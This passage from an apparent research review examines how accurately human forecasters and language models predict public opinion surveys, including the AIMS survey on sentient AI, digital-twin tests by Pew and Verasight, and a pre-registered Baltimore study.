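Five questions are a small sample, and the institute already had the answers when it chose the questions. If it picked results that had surprised its own researchers, the average error would be larger than on five items picked at random from the 77. Pauketat calls the exercise exploratory and warns against comparing its results directly with the researchers' predictions, because the formats differed.

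### How much comes from counting and wording

Part of the error may come from forecasters predicting percentages of all US adults, while the published results leave out people who chose "no opinion". Those people made up 16.9% of respondents on the ban, 14.5% on legal rights, 11.9% on AI welfare and 9.5% on harm to future generations. Leaving them out raises support for the ban, for example, from 48% to 57.7%. Counting them cuts the mean error from 18 points to 14, but the same three results still fall outside the middle 50%.

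Another part may come from people who tend to agree with any statement. *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that in the 2023 supplement, 71% agreed that they supported government regulation that slows AI development, and 37% agreed that they opposed it. If everyone had answered consistently, the two figures would add up to 100%. They add up to 108%, as they would if 8% of people agreed with both statements and everyone else agreed with exactly one.

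If a fraction *a* of respondents agree with everything and a fraction *t* of the rest really hold the view, the survey will show:

agreement = a + (1 − a) × t

If *a* is 0.08, the 37.2% agreement with legal rights would mean that 31.7% of the other 92% of respondents really support them. The next table applies both corrections. The second correction is only a rough guide, because the 8% comes from a different question in a later year, and people may agree more readily with statements about things they have never considered.

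| Item | Forecast | Published result | Counting "no opinion" | Also removing automatic agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could ever be sentient | 39 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Ban the development of sentient AI | 24 | 58 | 48 | 45 |
| Grant legal rights to sentient AI | 15 | 37 | 32 | 27 |
| AI welfare is one of the most important social issues | 4 | 30 | 27 | 21 |
| AI may be harmful to future generations | 66 | 69 | 63 | 60 |
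| Mean error | | 18 | 14 | 12 |

About two-thirds of the error remains. If automatic agreement explained all of the error, the forecasts would have been exactly right about people's real views. Solving the equation for *a* on that assumption gives 10% for harm to future generations, 26% for legal rights, 28% for AI welfare and 44% for the ban. The same people answered all four items, so a general habit of agreeing should have produced roughly the same figure each time.

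Pauketat and colleagues discuss this bias and another, people's tendency to give answers they think will look good. They are somewhat reassured that respondents also endorsed less kind statements, such as that AI should be subservient to humans (80%). That is decent evidence against the second bias but not the first, since someone who agrees with everything would agree with both kind and unkind statements.

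Careless answers are a less likely explanation. People who click at random choose one of the three "agree" options about half the time, so they pull every result toward 50%. They could not have raised support for the ban from 24% to 58%, and could have raised the figure for AI welfare from 4% to 30% only if they made up more than half the sample.

The most important problem may be that the titles of the Metaculus questions refer to people who "agreed with the statement" without defining agreement. Some forecasters may have left out "somewhat agree", as the two researchers did. If half of those who agreed had chosen "somewhat agree", leaving them out would reduce agreement to 24% of all respondents for the ban and 16% for legal rights, almost exactly the forecasts. For AI welfare it would be 13%, still more than three times the forecast. The one-half is an assumption, but the institute has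 published the individual answers, so anyone can replace it with the real proportion. The answers could not show which definition the forecasters had in mind.

### What respondents had in mind

The questionnaire was almost entirely about AI, and its definitions may have made respondents more sympathetic. It defined "robots/AIs" to include "virtual copies of human brains", and sentience as the capacity for experiences "such as happiness and suffering". Someone who reads those definitions before considering legal rights may picture a copied human mind, while a forecaster who read only the Metaculus title may have pictured a chatbot or a robot vacuum cleaner. Pauketat and colleagues report that respondents expressed more moral concern for digital copies of human brains than for video game characters.

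The word "sentient" may have raised support for legal rights in the 2023 surveys. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports that 37.7% supported legal rights for sentient AI in the main survey, while 26.8% supported legal rights for AI in the supplement, which left out the word. The surveys also differed in framing and question order, so the word may not account for the whole 11-point gap. Even the lower figure is well above the forecast of 15%.

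For AI welfare, the forecasters may have predicted the answers to a different kind of question. If a pollster asked Americans to name the most important issues facing the world, hardly anyone would name the welfare of robots, and 4% might even be too high. But the survey asked whether people agreed that it is "one of the most important social issues," and a respondent can agree with that about any number of issues. The institute used the same sentence for the welfare of animals and of the environment.

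### Did the forecasters project their own views?

People often assume that others think as they do. Metaculus users are probably more interested in technology than most people. If few of them wanted to ban sentient AI or worried about its welfare, they could have underestimated how many other people did.

This explanation does not fit the institute's researchers well, because they underestimated public concern for AI. Their institute favors wider moral concern, so projection should have led them to overestimate it. They may instead have thought their own views were rarer than they were, as people with an unusual cause might well do.

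The Metaculus forecast about whether AI could ever be sentient doesn't fit projection well either. If most forecasters thought that it could, which seems likely for people interested in AI, projection would have produced a forecast well above 50%. They predicted that 38.6% of people would say yes, slightly more than the share who did. In the survey, 41.5% were not sure.

None of this rules out projection on the other questions, because the published comparison does not include the forecasters' own opinions. Future studies could easily test for it by asking each forecaster to answer the survey as well as predict its results. If forecasters are projecting, those who support a ban should predict more public support for one than those who oppose it.

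### A more worried and more sympathetic public

The remaining explanation is that the forecasters were wrong about the public. On the ban, they seem to have misjudged how people would act on their worries. They correctly predicted that about two-thirds of Americans would think AI may harm future generations, but they expected only a quarter to support a ban on sentient AI, and more than half did. Support was even higher for banning AI-enhanced humans (63%) and robot-human hybrids (65%). Forecasters may have considered a global ban extreme, while many respondents apparently saw it as a sensible precaution.

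Polls that offer a choice between opposite positions support this view, because automatic agreement can't inflate their results. The research group AI Impacts lists several from 2023. In one by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 72% wanted to slow the development of AI and 12% wanted to speed it up. In another, by Rethink Priorities, respondents read arguments from both sides, and 51% supported a pause on AI research while 25% opposed it. In the AIMS supplement, support for a six-month pause was 69.1% when the question presented technology leaders' fears and 65.9% when it presented their critics' claims about economic benefits. These polls took place after the release of ChatGPT and were about slowing AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence of how people in 2021 viewed a ban on sentient AI.

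People can want to restrict AI without caring about it. In the 2021 data, caution about developing sentient AI did not correlate with moral consideration of it, so an explanation of the error on the ban doesn't explain the errors on legal rights and AI welfare. For those two, the case that the public is more sympathetic is weaker, because the definitions, the wording and respondents' tendency to agree with statements could all have pushed the results up.

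The 2021 results mostly held when the survey was repeated. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, compared 93 measures with those from 2021 and found a statistically significant change in only nine. Support for legal rights, at 37.7%, had barely changed. This rules out an unusual sample as the explanation for the 2021 results, but not biased wording, which would skew the answers similarly each time.

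### Later forecasts of opinion on AI

The institute also registered the 2023 and 2024 waves in advance, but its reports on them give no new predictions. The report on the 2024 wave, by Pauketat and colleagues, still compares the results with the predictions from 2021. It is therefore unknown whether the researchers would have corrected their errors after seeing one set of results.

Anyone who used the 2021 results as a forecast for 2023 would have missed support for the ban by about four points and support for legal rights by about one. The Metaculus forecasters, who had no earlier survey to copy, missed the 2021 results by 33 and 22 points.

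Other public forecasts of opinion on AI seem to be rare. Metaculus has one on the percentage of Americans who will consider AI or the advancement of technology the most important problem in January 2028. With 143 people forecasting, the median was 20% and the middle 50% ran from 9% to 37%. That range is 28 points wide, while the range for the 2022 forecast on AI welfare was five. Some of the extra width is due to the longer wait, since opinion could change a great deal before 2028. The forecast covers the percentage "mentioning" the problem, which suggests that respondents will name it themselves. If so, a habit of agreeing with statements cannot affect the result.

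## Language models tested on past surveys and on polls taken after their training

The people who forecast the first AIMS survey had hardly any earlier polls to work from. Language models have learned from far more polling than those forecasters are likely to have read. Researchers have tested these models on old surveys, whose results the models may recall, and on polls taken after their training ended.

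### Questions withheld from old surveys

In 2023, Kim and Lee ran an early test with a system built on Alpaca-7B, a small open model. They trained it on the answers of 68,846 Americans to 3,110 General Social Survey questions from 1972 to 2021. When they hid the answers to a question in only some years, the predicted national levels of support correlated 0.98 with the real ones. When they hid every answer to a question, the correlation fell to 0.67, so the predictions accounted for less than half of the variation in support between questions.

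Predictions about individuals were also less accurate in the second test. Given one person who agreed with a statement and one who disagreed, the system correctly identified which was which 86% of the time in the first test and 73% in the second. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The first test covers old questions at new dates, while the second is closer to new wording on an old subject.

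SimBench, a benchmark that Hu and colleagues published in 2026, covers a wider range of material by combining twenty datasets on how people answer surveys and behave in experiments. A score of 100 means a perfect forecast, and 0 means one no better than giving every option an equal share. The best model tested scored 40.8, and models had particular trouble with specific demographic groups.

Bang and colleagues put their 961 older questions, taken from SimBench, to sixteen newer models. Depending on the model, the forecasts were as accurate as a poll of 6 to 23 random people. On a question that splits 60 to 40, a poll of 6 people is typically off by about 20 percentage points, and a poll of 23 by about 10.

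These averages combine surveys with very different results. The table shows the worth of five of the models on some of the older surveys and on the October and November 2026 polls. OpinionQA is a collection of questions that Pew asked Americans.

| | General Social Survey | OpinionQA | European Social Survey | Afrobarometer | Latinobarómetro | New US polls | New polls elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
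| Equal shares | 7 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17 | 14 | 17 | 8 | 10 | 18 | 16 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 59 | 30 | 36 | 16 | 17 | 42 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 40 | 35 | 13 | 17 | 36 | 28 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 345 | 79 | 45 | 17 | 17 | 54 | 44 |

In Africa and Latin America, even the best model's predictions were only as accurate as a survey of 17 people. On GlobalOpinionQA, which covers many countries, they were as accurate as a survey of 13. Samples that small have a typical error of 12 to 14 points on a question that splits 60 to 40. From OLMo-3-7B to Fable 5.2, the equivalent number of respondents rose about tenfold on OpinionQA, which uses US surveys, but only about threefold on Afrobarometer. Forecasts of how people will judge companion AI are therefore likely to have larger errors outside the United States and Europe, even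 with the strongest models.

### A group's earlier answers as clues

The Collective Intelligence Project, which runs the Global Dialogues, designed a held-out test on attitudes to AI, described in *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*. The tester gives the model a group's traits, such as region, age and religion, and some of the group's real answers. The model then predicts what percentage of the group chose each option on another question from the same data.

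In one illustration, the group is urban American women aged 18 to 25. According to the prompt, 70% of them find emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable, and 40% are neutral about emotional bonds with fictional characters. The model must predict how acceptable they find emotional bonds with AI chatbots. The announcement describes a pilot and plans for a leaderboard but includes no scores.

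A good score on this question would need careful interpretation because pets, fictional characters and chatbots look like items from a single battery, a set of questions with the same wording and answer options. In the polls that Bang and colleagues studied, the strongest models were worth more than five times as much when they had real results for another item from the same battery. A fair baseline would therefore use the same clues, for example by copying the group's answers about fictional characters. Pollsters have also now asked the question about chatbots, so a newer model may have learned the results. The format would better suit a new item, such as an emotional bond with an AI imitation of a dead parent, if nobody has polled on it.

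CIP also wants to measure whether models change their forecasts when they get new facts about a group. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) tested this across 125 countries. Four models predicted what people in each country believe about others' willingness to act on climate change, using facts that included how willing those people were themselves. The researchers then reversed those facts, so that willing countries appeared unwilling and vice versa.

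The false facts made every model's forecasts less accurate, which would not have happened if the models had only recalled a figure for each country. GPT's average error rose from 13.2 to 18.5 points and Llama's from 6.7 to 8.3. Claude's error, the smallest at the start, rose only from 5.4 to 6.2. Claude may have relied more on prior information about each country, or it may have given this one fact less weight.

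### Signs of recall

Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on the General Social Survey, which corresponds to a typical error of under three points on a question that splits 60 to 40. On the other six survey programs, the same model was worth between 13 and 79 respondents. Bang and colleagues treat the General Social Survey result as a possible sign that the model had memorized the survey, which researchers and journalists often cite.

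Easier questions are a less likely explanation. Equal shares were worth about seven respondents on both the General Social Survey and the European Social Survey, so by that measure the two are about equally hard. GPT-6.1-sol was worth 59 respondents on the General Social Survey and 36 on the European one, and OLMo-3-7B did about equally well on both. Fable 5.2's figure was almost eight times higher on the General Social Survey, but the comparison included only 21 questions from that survey, a small number for estimating a ratio.

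Removing the 21 suspicious questions from the 961 would lower Fable 5.2's overall worth only slightly, from 23.2 to about 22.7, if all questions were equally divisive. Worth depends on average squared error, so 21 nearly perfect forecasts cannot make up for large errors elsewhere. A model may also have memorized part of the other surveys, which would be harder to notice.

The same pattern appears in forecasts for groups. For twenty groups in General Social Survey data from 2016 to 2022, Fable 5.2's forecasts were as accurate as a survey of 169 members of the group. For Democrats, Republicans and independents in the new polls, they were as accurate as a survey of 35. The groups and questions also differ, so recall may not explain the whole gap. Still, a researcher who tested the model only on the General Social Survey would have expected far better results than it achieved on the new polls.

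### Polls from October and November 2026

The 250 newer questions rule out direct recall if the dates are right. Bang and colleagues asked the models for their training cutoffs. The Claude models gave June 2026, and the GPT models gave dates from June 2024 to August 2025. Models can be wrong about their own training, so this is weaker evidence than a developer's records. The five open models were released before the first poll began in October, so this doubt doesn't apply to them.

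On these polls, taken after the models' training, the sixteen models' forecasts were as accurate as polling 7 to 49 respondents. For a question that splits 60 to 40, this again means a typical error of about 19 points for the weakest model and 7 for the strongest. The models scored higher than on the older surveys, whereas their scores should have fallen sharply if recall had been the main source of their accuracy. The ranking of the models was almost the same on both sets (a rank correlation of 0.98).

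Scores rose mainly because the new polls came from countries whose answers are easier to predict. Of the 250 questions, 149 came from the United States, 37 from Britain, 28 from Australia, 16 from Canada, and four from each of five countries in continental Europe. None came from Africa, Asia or Latin America, so the evidence that models do badly there comes only from older surveys.

Comparing only American questions is fairer. From OpinionQA to the new US polls, Fable 5.2's worth fell from 79 to 54, while GPT-6.1-sol's rose from 30 to 42. But the new questions were somewhat easier, since the worth of equal shares rose from 3.0 to 4.6. Fable 5.2's squared error was about 26 times smaller than that of equal shares on the old questions and 12 times smaller on the new ones. GPT-6.1-sol's was about 10 times smaller on the old questions and 9 times smaller on the new ones. If Fable 5.2 recalled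 some results for the older questions, that would explain the difference between the two models. GPT-6.1-sol seems to have lost almost no accuracy relative to equal shares when recall became impossible.

Bang and colleagues ran the models after these polls were public, mostly on 10 and 11 November. To guard against adjusting their methods to fit the results, they had set aside two weekly reports from a US poll by The Economist and YouGov as a final check. On these, the eleven GPT and Claude models were worth 12 to 33 respondents. The best score on the five earlier weekly reports was similar, at 31 respondents for Fable 5.2.

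### How new the questions were

Sixteen of the 250 new poll questions were ones that pollsters ask regularly, such as presidential approval. Bang and colleagues found that leaving them out lowered Fable 5.2's worth only slightly, from 49 to 48.

Repetition mattered more in the weekly polls. On the 38 questions that appeared in more than one of the five reports, the best model was as accurate as a poll of 75 respondents, compared with 28 respondents on the 208 questions that appeared only once. For a question that splits 60 to 40, that means a typical error of about 6 points on repeated questions and 9 on the others. Pollsters usually repeat questions about well-known people and long-running disputes, which models have learned a lot about even without that week's results.

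Even on questions the weekly poll had asked before, the models' forecasts were less accurate than the poll's previous result. On 44 such questions, usually repeated after about twelve days, copying the previous result was as accurate as asking 286 people. The best model that wasn't given that result was as accurate as asking 86 people.

A question that appeared once in five weeks may still be about a familiar issue. Most of the new polls were about politics around a US election. People can often answer a new question about a particular bill or scandal from party loyalty, which pollsters have measured for decades. The score of 28 is therefore probably too optimistic for questions on which neither political party has a familiar position, such as who owes the money when one AI agent hires another.

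Lehr and colleagues (2024) similarly found that ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success with highly novel data. Models have improved greatly since then, so the finding does not show how current models would perform. Comparing known and novel results within one study is still worth repeating with current models.

### Errors that models share

About half of Fable 5.2's squared error came from the worst tenth of the 961 questions. If those questions were about as divisive as the rest, its forecasts for them were as accurate as asking four or five people. Predicting equal shares for every answer was about that accurate on average over the whole set. On the other nine-tenths, Fable 5.2's forecasts were as accurate as asking about 43 people. Users do not know in advance whether their question will be one that the model forecasts badly.

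Bang and colleagues found that models tend to make similar errors, which limits the value of checking one model's forecast against another's. The average squared distance from the real answers was 0.028 for Fable 5.2's forecasts and 0.031 for those of GPT-6-astra, the second-best model. If the two models' errors had been unrelated, the average squared distance between their forecasts would have been about 0.059, the sum of those figures. It was only 0.011, which implies a correlation of about 0.8 between the errors.

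When Fable 5.2 missed a share by more than five percentage points, the second-best model missed in the same direction 93% of the time. So if two models both predict 60% support for a proposal, their agreement does little to rule out a true figure of 45%. Combining many models also helped little. On the new polls, the sixteen models together would have been as accurate as a sample of 331 respondents if their errors had been unrelated. The best weighted combination was only as accurate as a sample of 50, compared with 49 for Fable 5.2 alone.

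Bang and colleagues think this happens because the models learn from much the same public record and miss the same information. These shared gaps could be larger on an unfamiliar subject. If most writing about AI rights comes from people with strong views on it, every model may make the same wrong guess about everyone else.

### Predicting the results of experiments

The best-known favorable evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers give different groups different texts and compare their answers. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 registered experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants in total, for *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Nature, 2026). They had GPT-4 answer as people with various demographic profiles who had read each text. The predicted effect was the difference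 between its average answers under two conditions.

The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training cutoff, so recall of the results cannot explain it. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, covered a slightly different set of 476 effects and reported correlations of 0.85 overall and 0.90 for the unpublished studies.

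An unpublished result can still concern a familiar issue, as when a new experiment tests an appeal to patriotism or another kind of message whose effects earlier studies have described. Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations on a second collection of 15 megastudies (large experiments that compare many interventions at once), though these correlations were comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

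GPT-4 also overestimated the size of the effects. Its predictions were about twice as large as the real effects, according to an article on the study by Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still be too large, as an invented experiment on AI agents shows. Every participant reads about an agent that overspends, and some also read one extra detail. The figures are the percentage of participants who say the owner should pay.

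| Version of the story | Real share | Forecast share | Real effect | Forecast effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra detail | 30 | 50 | | |
| The owner ignored a warning | 42 | 74 | +12 | +24 |
| The owner never read the terms | 35 | 60 | +5 | +10 |
| The maker advertised the agent as needing no supervision | 22 | 34 | −8 | −16 |

Each forecast effect is exactly double the real one, so the correlation between them is 1, but the forecast shares are wrong by 22 points on average. A researcher could use these forecasts to learn which detail matters most, but a regulator who used them to judge whether most people would make the owner pay would get the wrong answer for two of the four versions.

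Predicting an effect is easier in one respect than predicting a level of support, because an error that is the same in every version cancels out. Effects in survey experiments also tend to be small, so a forecast of no effect is often only a few points off. Forecasters have no similarly safe guess for the level of support for AI rights.

Consistent exaggeration is easy to correct. Halving the three predicted effects in the table would make them all exactly right. A researcher could estimate the correction from past experiments and apply it to a new one, but couldn't be sure that an experiment on a novel issue needed the same correction.

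The exaggerated effects appeared when Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate other people reading material from real experiments. Schröder and colleagues collected models' own moral ratings of scenarios, which hardly moved when a few changed words reversed a scenario's meaning. Both results may hold because the tasks differed. A model may exaggerate the effect of an obvious argument and still miss one altered word. Forecasts for paired questions about companion AI could overstate or miss the effect of the difference between the questions, depending on how noticeable it is.

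Bickley reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. This fits Bang and colleagues' finding about shared errors. A second language model adds little because it makes the same mistakes as the first, while people seem to make somewhat different ones. On a new AI issue, the gain would depend on whether people's and models' errors still differed. Averaging their forecasts would not help much if both underestimated the public's sympathy for AI, as the forecasters of the 2021 AIMS survey did.

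### Tests in which simulated respondents failed

Pew's tests in September 2026 used *digital twins*, simulated respondents that each represent a particular real person and draw on information about that person. Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The twins also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

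Contamination can't explain these poor results, because seeing some of the published answers in training should have improved a model's forecasts. The date of a question also matters, since a model trained before an important event may describe opinion as it was before the event. Pew treated "timely and topical" questions separately.

Exaggerated group differences would be a serious problem for a question about AI agents. Suppose 50% of Boomers and 40% of Millennials want the company to pay for an unauthorized purchase. A simulation that gives 80% and 20% gets the direction right, and its average for the two groups is almost right. But it increases the gap from 10 points to 60, which makes a small generational difference look like a major conflict.

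Bickley reports that GPT-4 predicted experimental effects somewhat more accurately for white and Republican samples, whereas Pew found larger errors for Republicans. Both can be true, because Bickley measured changes in opinion and Pew measured levels. A model could misjudge how Republicans feel about a policy and still correctly predict how much a message will change their views. The two studies' results for Black respondents agree.

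Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, has published a series of unfavorable tests. It reports that in its experiments with digital twins, a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. Both questions had appeared in earlier polls, and only the date was new. On newer or less prominent questions, the error was as high as 12.8 points.

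Increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. A larger simulation reduces random variation between runs, but it does not correct a model's errors about what people think. Using newer models, combining models or adding live news did not improve the answers either, and some of these changes made them worse.

Morris and Leff (2026), in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, extended the tests to non-political subjects and found that simulated respondents failed to reproduce people's answers there too. Researchers submitted the questions for a survey of 2,000 US adults in December 2025. Verasight published the comparison on 13 January 2026, so the model's training data is very unlikely to have included the results. The first question listed in Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* is about taking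 a "digital detox" for wellbeing. When people could choose several options, the simulated respondents left out some that a noticeable share of real people had picked.

That last mistake matters for liability questions because a legislator may not have considered an unpopular answer, such as making the retailer pay. If the simulation never produces that answer, a survey designer who uses the simulation as a pilot may leave it off the questionnaire and never learn that a tenth of people would have chosen it.

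Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the most clearly dated test, compares simulated polls with the results of 14 races. The simulations had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points in the margin between the two parties, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls. An error in the margin is twice the error in either party's share, so the simulations were about four points off on each share. This error is small compared with those in the other tests, but elections are among the least novel subjects to forecast.

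### Why the verdicts differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. If 6.8 points is an average absolute error, THESEUS was about as accurate as a random sample of 30 people, which would miss the shares on a question that splits 60 to 40 by about 7 points on average. That is close to the sample of 28 people that Bang and colleagues report as equivalent to the best model on questions that appeared once. Verasight calls the simulation a failure compared with a full survey, while Bang and colleagues find it useful compared with a handful of interviews. Both are right, but Verasight's conclusion is more relevant to a reader who needs to know whether support is above or below 50%, unless the forecast is far from 50%.

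Lagonsin (2026), in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study*, reports on a British study led by the London School of Economics and New York University. The study compared one commercial simulation with seven online sampling services, using answers from 7,755 people, and found that the simulation came close to the human panels. But human panels can differ a great deal from one another. For example, support for a ban on sentient AI was nine points lower on Prolific than in the usual AIMS sample. A simulation could therefore be as close to each panel as the panels are to each other and still be several points away from the population.

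*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), by Peng, Gui and colleagues, compared people with their own digital twins in 19 registered studies and found only a weak match between a person's answers and the twin's. This is discouraging for predicting what one person will say or buy, but it does not rule out accurate predictions of group totals.

How researchers used the models could also explain part of the gap. Pew and Verasight simulated individual respondents, while Bang and colleagues mostly asked for the shares directly. Asking directly halved GPT-4o's error in the test by Jang and colleagues but made little difference for Fable 5.2, so the method probably matters less for the newest models.

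The two sides also disagree about whether stronger models forecast better. In its first report, Verasight tried five OpenAI models and got the best results from GPT-4o-mini, a small one. Two later and stronger models, o3 and GPT-5, did worse. In the tests by Bang and colleagues, stronger models nearly always forecast better, and worth on the new polls rose from 14 for GPT-6-luna to 35 for GPT-6-astra. Verasight's results may therefore be a poor guide to current models, particularly when a researcher asks a model for shares instead of having it simulate people.

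Where they overlap most, the studies agree that models do best on national results for questions that American pollsters ask often, and worse on questions asked only once, small groups, and countries with less text online. Forecasting how groups or many countries will answer an AI-ethics question with no polling history would involve at least two of these difficulties.

### Questions about AI itself

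None of the accuracy figures above is specific to AI. Bang and colleagues break their results down by survey and country but not by subject, and most of their new polls are about politics. Their closest test to AI involved a different kind of judgment, in which people chose between four chatbot replies to the same prompt. Twelve models tried to predict how the choices would divide on 130 prompts, each judged by at least 26 people. The models' predictions were as accurate as a sample of between 5 and 14 people. Pollsters do not ask which of four replies people prefer, so the models had little polling history to use. The best score was well below the 49 that Fable 5.2 reached on the new polls, but the tasks are too different to attribute the gap to novelty alone.

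If true support on a question is 31%, the latest AIMS figure for legal rights, a forecast as accurate as a poll of 28 respondents would typically miss by about 9 points, and one as accurate as a poll of 5 would miss by about 21. The Metaculus medians for the 2021 survey were about as accurate as a poll of 5. A language model that did as well on novel AI questions as on ordinary one-off poll questions would therefore be much more accurate than those human forecasts, but it still could not reliably distinguish 31% from 40%.

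Models may do worse on AI than on other subjects. People who write about AI online are probably more interested in it than the average respondent, much as Metaculus users are. Developers also train chatbots in how to discuss their own consciousness and moral status, and that training could affect a simulated respondent's answer about AI rights more than its answer about taxes. This effect should be smaller when a model is asked directly what share of people would choose each answer, because it does not have to express a view of its own. Researchers could test these hypotheses by comparing errors on AI questions with errors on equally unfamiliar questions about, say, animal welfare or gene editing.

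A test on the November 2026 AIMS wave would use answers collected after the cutoffs that all sixteen models reported, but the wave repeats questions from earlier ones. Copying the 2024 result for a ban on sentient AI predicts the 2026 result as accurately as surveying about 240 people, and a model could match that accuracy by recalling the 2024 report. A more informative test would need new questions, for example on the duties of companies that run AI companions.

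## Language models tested on predictions registered before fieldwork

The Baltimore study by Bafna and colleagues seems to be the only completed test in which researchers registered a language model's forecasts for new survey questions before surveying anyone. The questions are about neighborhoods, transport and housing, not AI, but the study is the best available evidence on how well a model predicts answers that nobody has collected yet.

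The Baltimore Area Survey interviews a new sample of adults from Baltimore City and the separate Baltimore County every year. Bafna and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, the profile and 258 earlier answers of each of the 1,271 people interviewed in 2025. The model then answered the 2026 survey's new questions as each person. From these replies they calculated each question's average answer on a scale from 0 to 1, the variance (how far the answers spread), and the gaps between several pairs of groups. They registered these predictions on 8 July, before 1,161 residents took the survey.

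One question asked how satisfied people were with the businesses in or near their neighborhood. The forecast average was 0.55, between "somewhat" and "very satisfied", and the forecast variance was 0.03. City residents were forecast to be 0.65 standard deviations less satisfied than county residents. In the survey, the average was also 0.55, but the variance was 0.07 and the gap was 0.48 standard deviations.

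Bafna and colleagues chose the model and prompt in a pilot on the 2024 survey, where GPT-4.1 beat six other models with a rank correlation of 0.76 for average answers. Picking the best of seven models on old data tends to inflate the score, as does any recall of the old results. The correlation on the new questions was 0.71, so neither problem seems to have raised the pilot score much.

### How well GPT-4.1 ranked the questions

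The table gives the rank correlations on the 22 main questions (21 for the group gaps, because every simulated respondent gave the same answer about cycling). The last column gives the expected score for a perfect forecast, estimated with the Spearman–Brown formula.

| What the ranking is based on | GPT-4.1 | Two halves of the real respondents | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
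| Variance | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Gap between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Gap between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gap between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.72 |

Four of the six rankings passed their registered thresholds. Variance and the conservative-liberal gap failed.

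The 0.88 for gaps between city and county is the most impressive result. A rough calculation from the split halves suggests that a pilot would need a few hundred residents to rank those gaps as well, because a gap between two groups is hard to measure in a small sample. The 0.71 for average answers is much less impressive, since a pilot of a dozen residents or fewer would typically do as well. The questions rank in nearly the same order however the sample is split, so almost all of the shortfall from a perfect correlation is the model's error. Changing opinion can't explain the shortfall either, because the 2025 and 2026 rankings correlated at 0.98 for 44 questions asked in both years.

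GPT-4.1 predicted the direction of group gaps better than their size. The average gap between full-time workers and the unemployed was 0.72 standard deviations in the forecasts and 0.32 in the survey. The figures were 0.45 and 0.29 for city and county residents, and 0.41 and 0.31 for Black and White residents. Sampling error tends to inflate measured gaps, so GPT-4.1 probably exaggerated the true gaps even more than these figures suggest. It forecast that full-time workers would trust Johns Hopkins University 0.80 standard deviations more than the unemployed would, but the survey found a gap of 0.02. Pew's digital twins also exaggerated group differences.

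The exception was ideology, where GPT-4.1 got the direction of the difference between conservatives and liberals right on only 52% of the questions, about chance. The differences averaged only 0.15 standard deviations, about as small as it had forecast. It had also failed on ideology in the pilot. Ideology may be of little use for forecasting in this survey, because many of the questions are about things like windows and shops, and Baltimore is liberal, with 412 liberals and 211 conservatives in the sample.

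Bafna and colleagues also tried two versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on real answers from 2024 or 2025. Neither ranked average answers better than the original did, but both passed the threshold for variance, at 0.43 and 0.44. On ideology, one scored 0.11 and the other 0.54. The 0.54 is no longer statistically significant if any one of six questions is removed, so it may be due to chance.

### Right order, wrong levels

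The errors were much larger in the full distributions than in the averages. Bafna and colleagues compared simulated and real answers with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The distributions differed significantly on 20 of the 22 questions.

With samples of this size, a gap of about six percentage points anywhere on the scale is enough to fail, and two surveys of real people from different panels could easily fail as well. The sizes of the gaps are therefore more informative than that count. When asked how often they had walked in the past 30 days, 85% of simulated respondents chose "a few times a week", compared with 16% of real ones. When asked where they would prefer to live in three years, 75% of simulated respondents chose their current home, compared with 30% of real ones.

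The next table shows how such errors affect the ranking, which runs from the lowest of the 22 averages (place 1) to the highest (place 22). For the travel questions, a higher average means that people travel that way *less* often.

| Question | Forecast average | Survey average | Forecast place | Survey place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of deportation | 0.02 | 0.16 | 1 | 3 |
| Vacant lots as a problem | 0.16 | 0.13 | 3 | 2 |
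| Walking | 0.30 | 0.67 | 9 (tied) | 20 |
| Difficulty of finding an equivalent home | 0.59 | 0.40 | 20 | 9 |
| Public transit | 0.90 | 0.87 | 21 | 21 |
| Cycling | 1.00 | 0.95 | 22 | 22 |

The actual averages run from 0.09 to 0.95, and half of the forecasts missed by 0.06 or less, so most errors were too small to move a question far in the ranking. Knowing that hardly anyone in Baltimore cycles is enough to rank cycling last. The questions about walking and finding a home account for nearly half of the sum of squared rank differences in Spearman's formula, and three more questions (two about moving, one about windows) bring that to about three-quarters.

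Large errors also worsen an accuracy score much more than they worsen a rank correlation. Bang and colleagues' measure, which expresses a forecast's worth as a number of respondents, can be adapted to averages by dividing the average variance of people's answers by the forecasts' mean squared error. For the 22 questions, that is 0.095 / 0.023, or about 4, so GPT-4.1's forecasts were on average about as accurate as the average answer of four randomly chosen residents.

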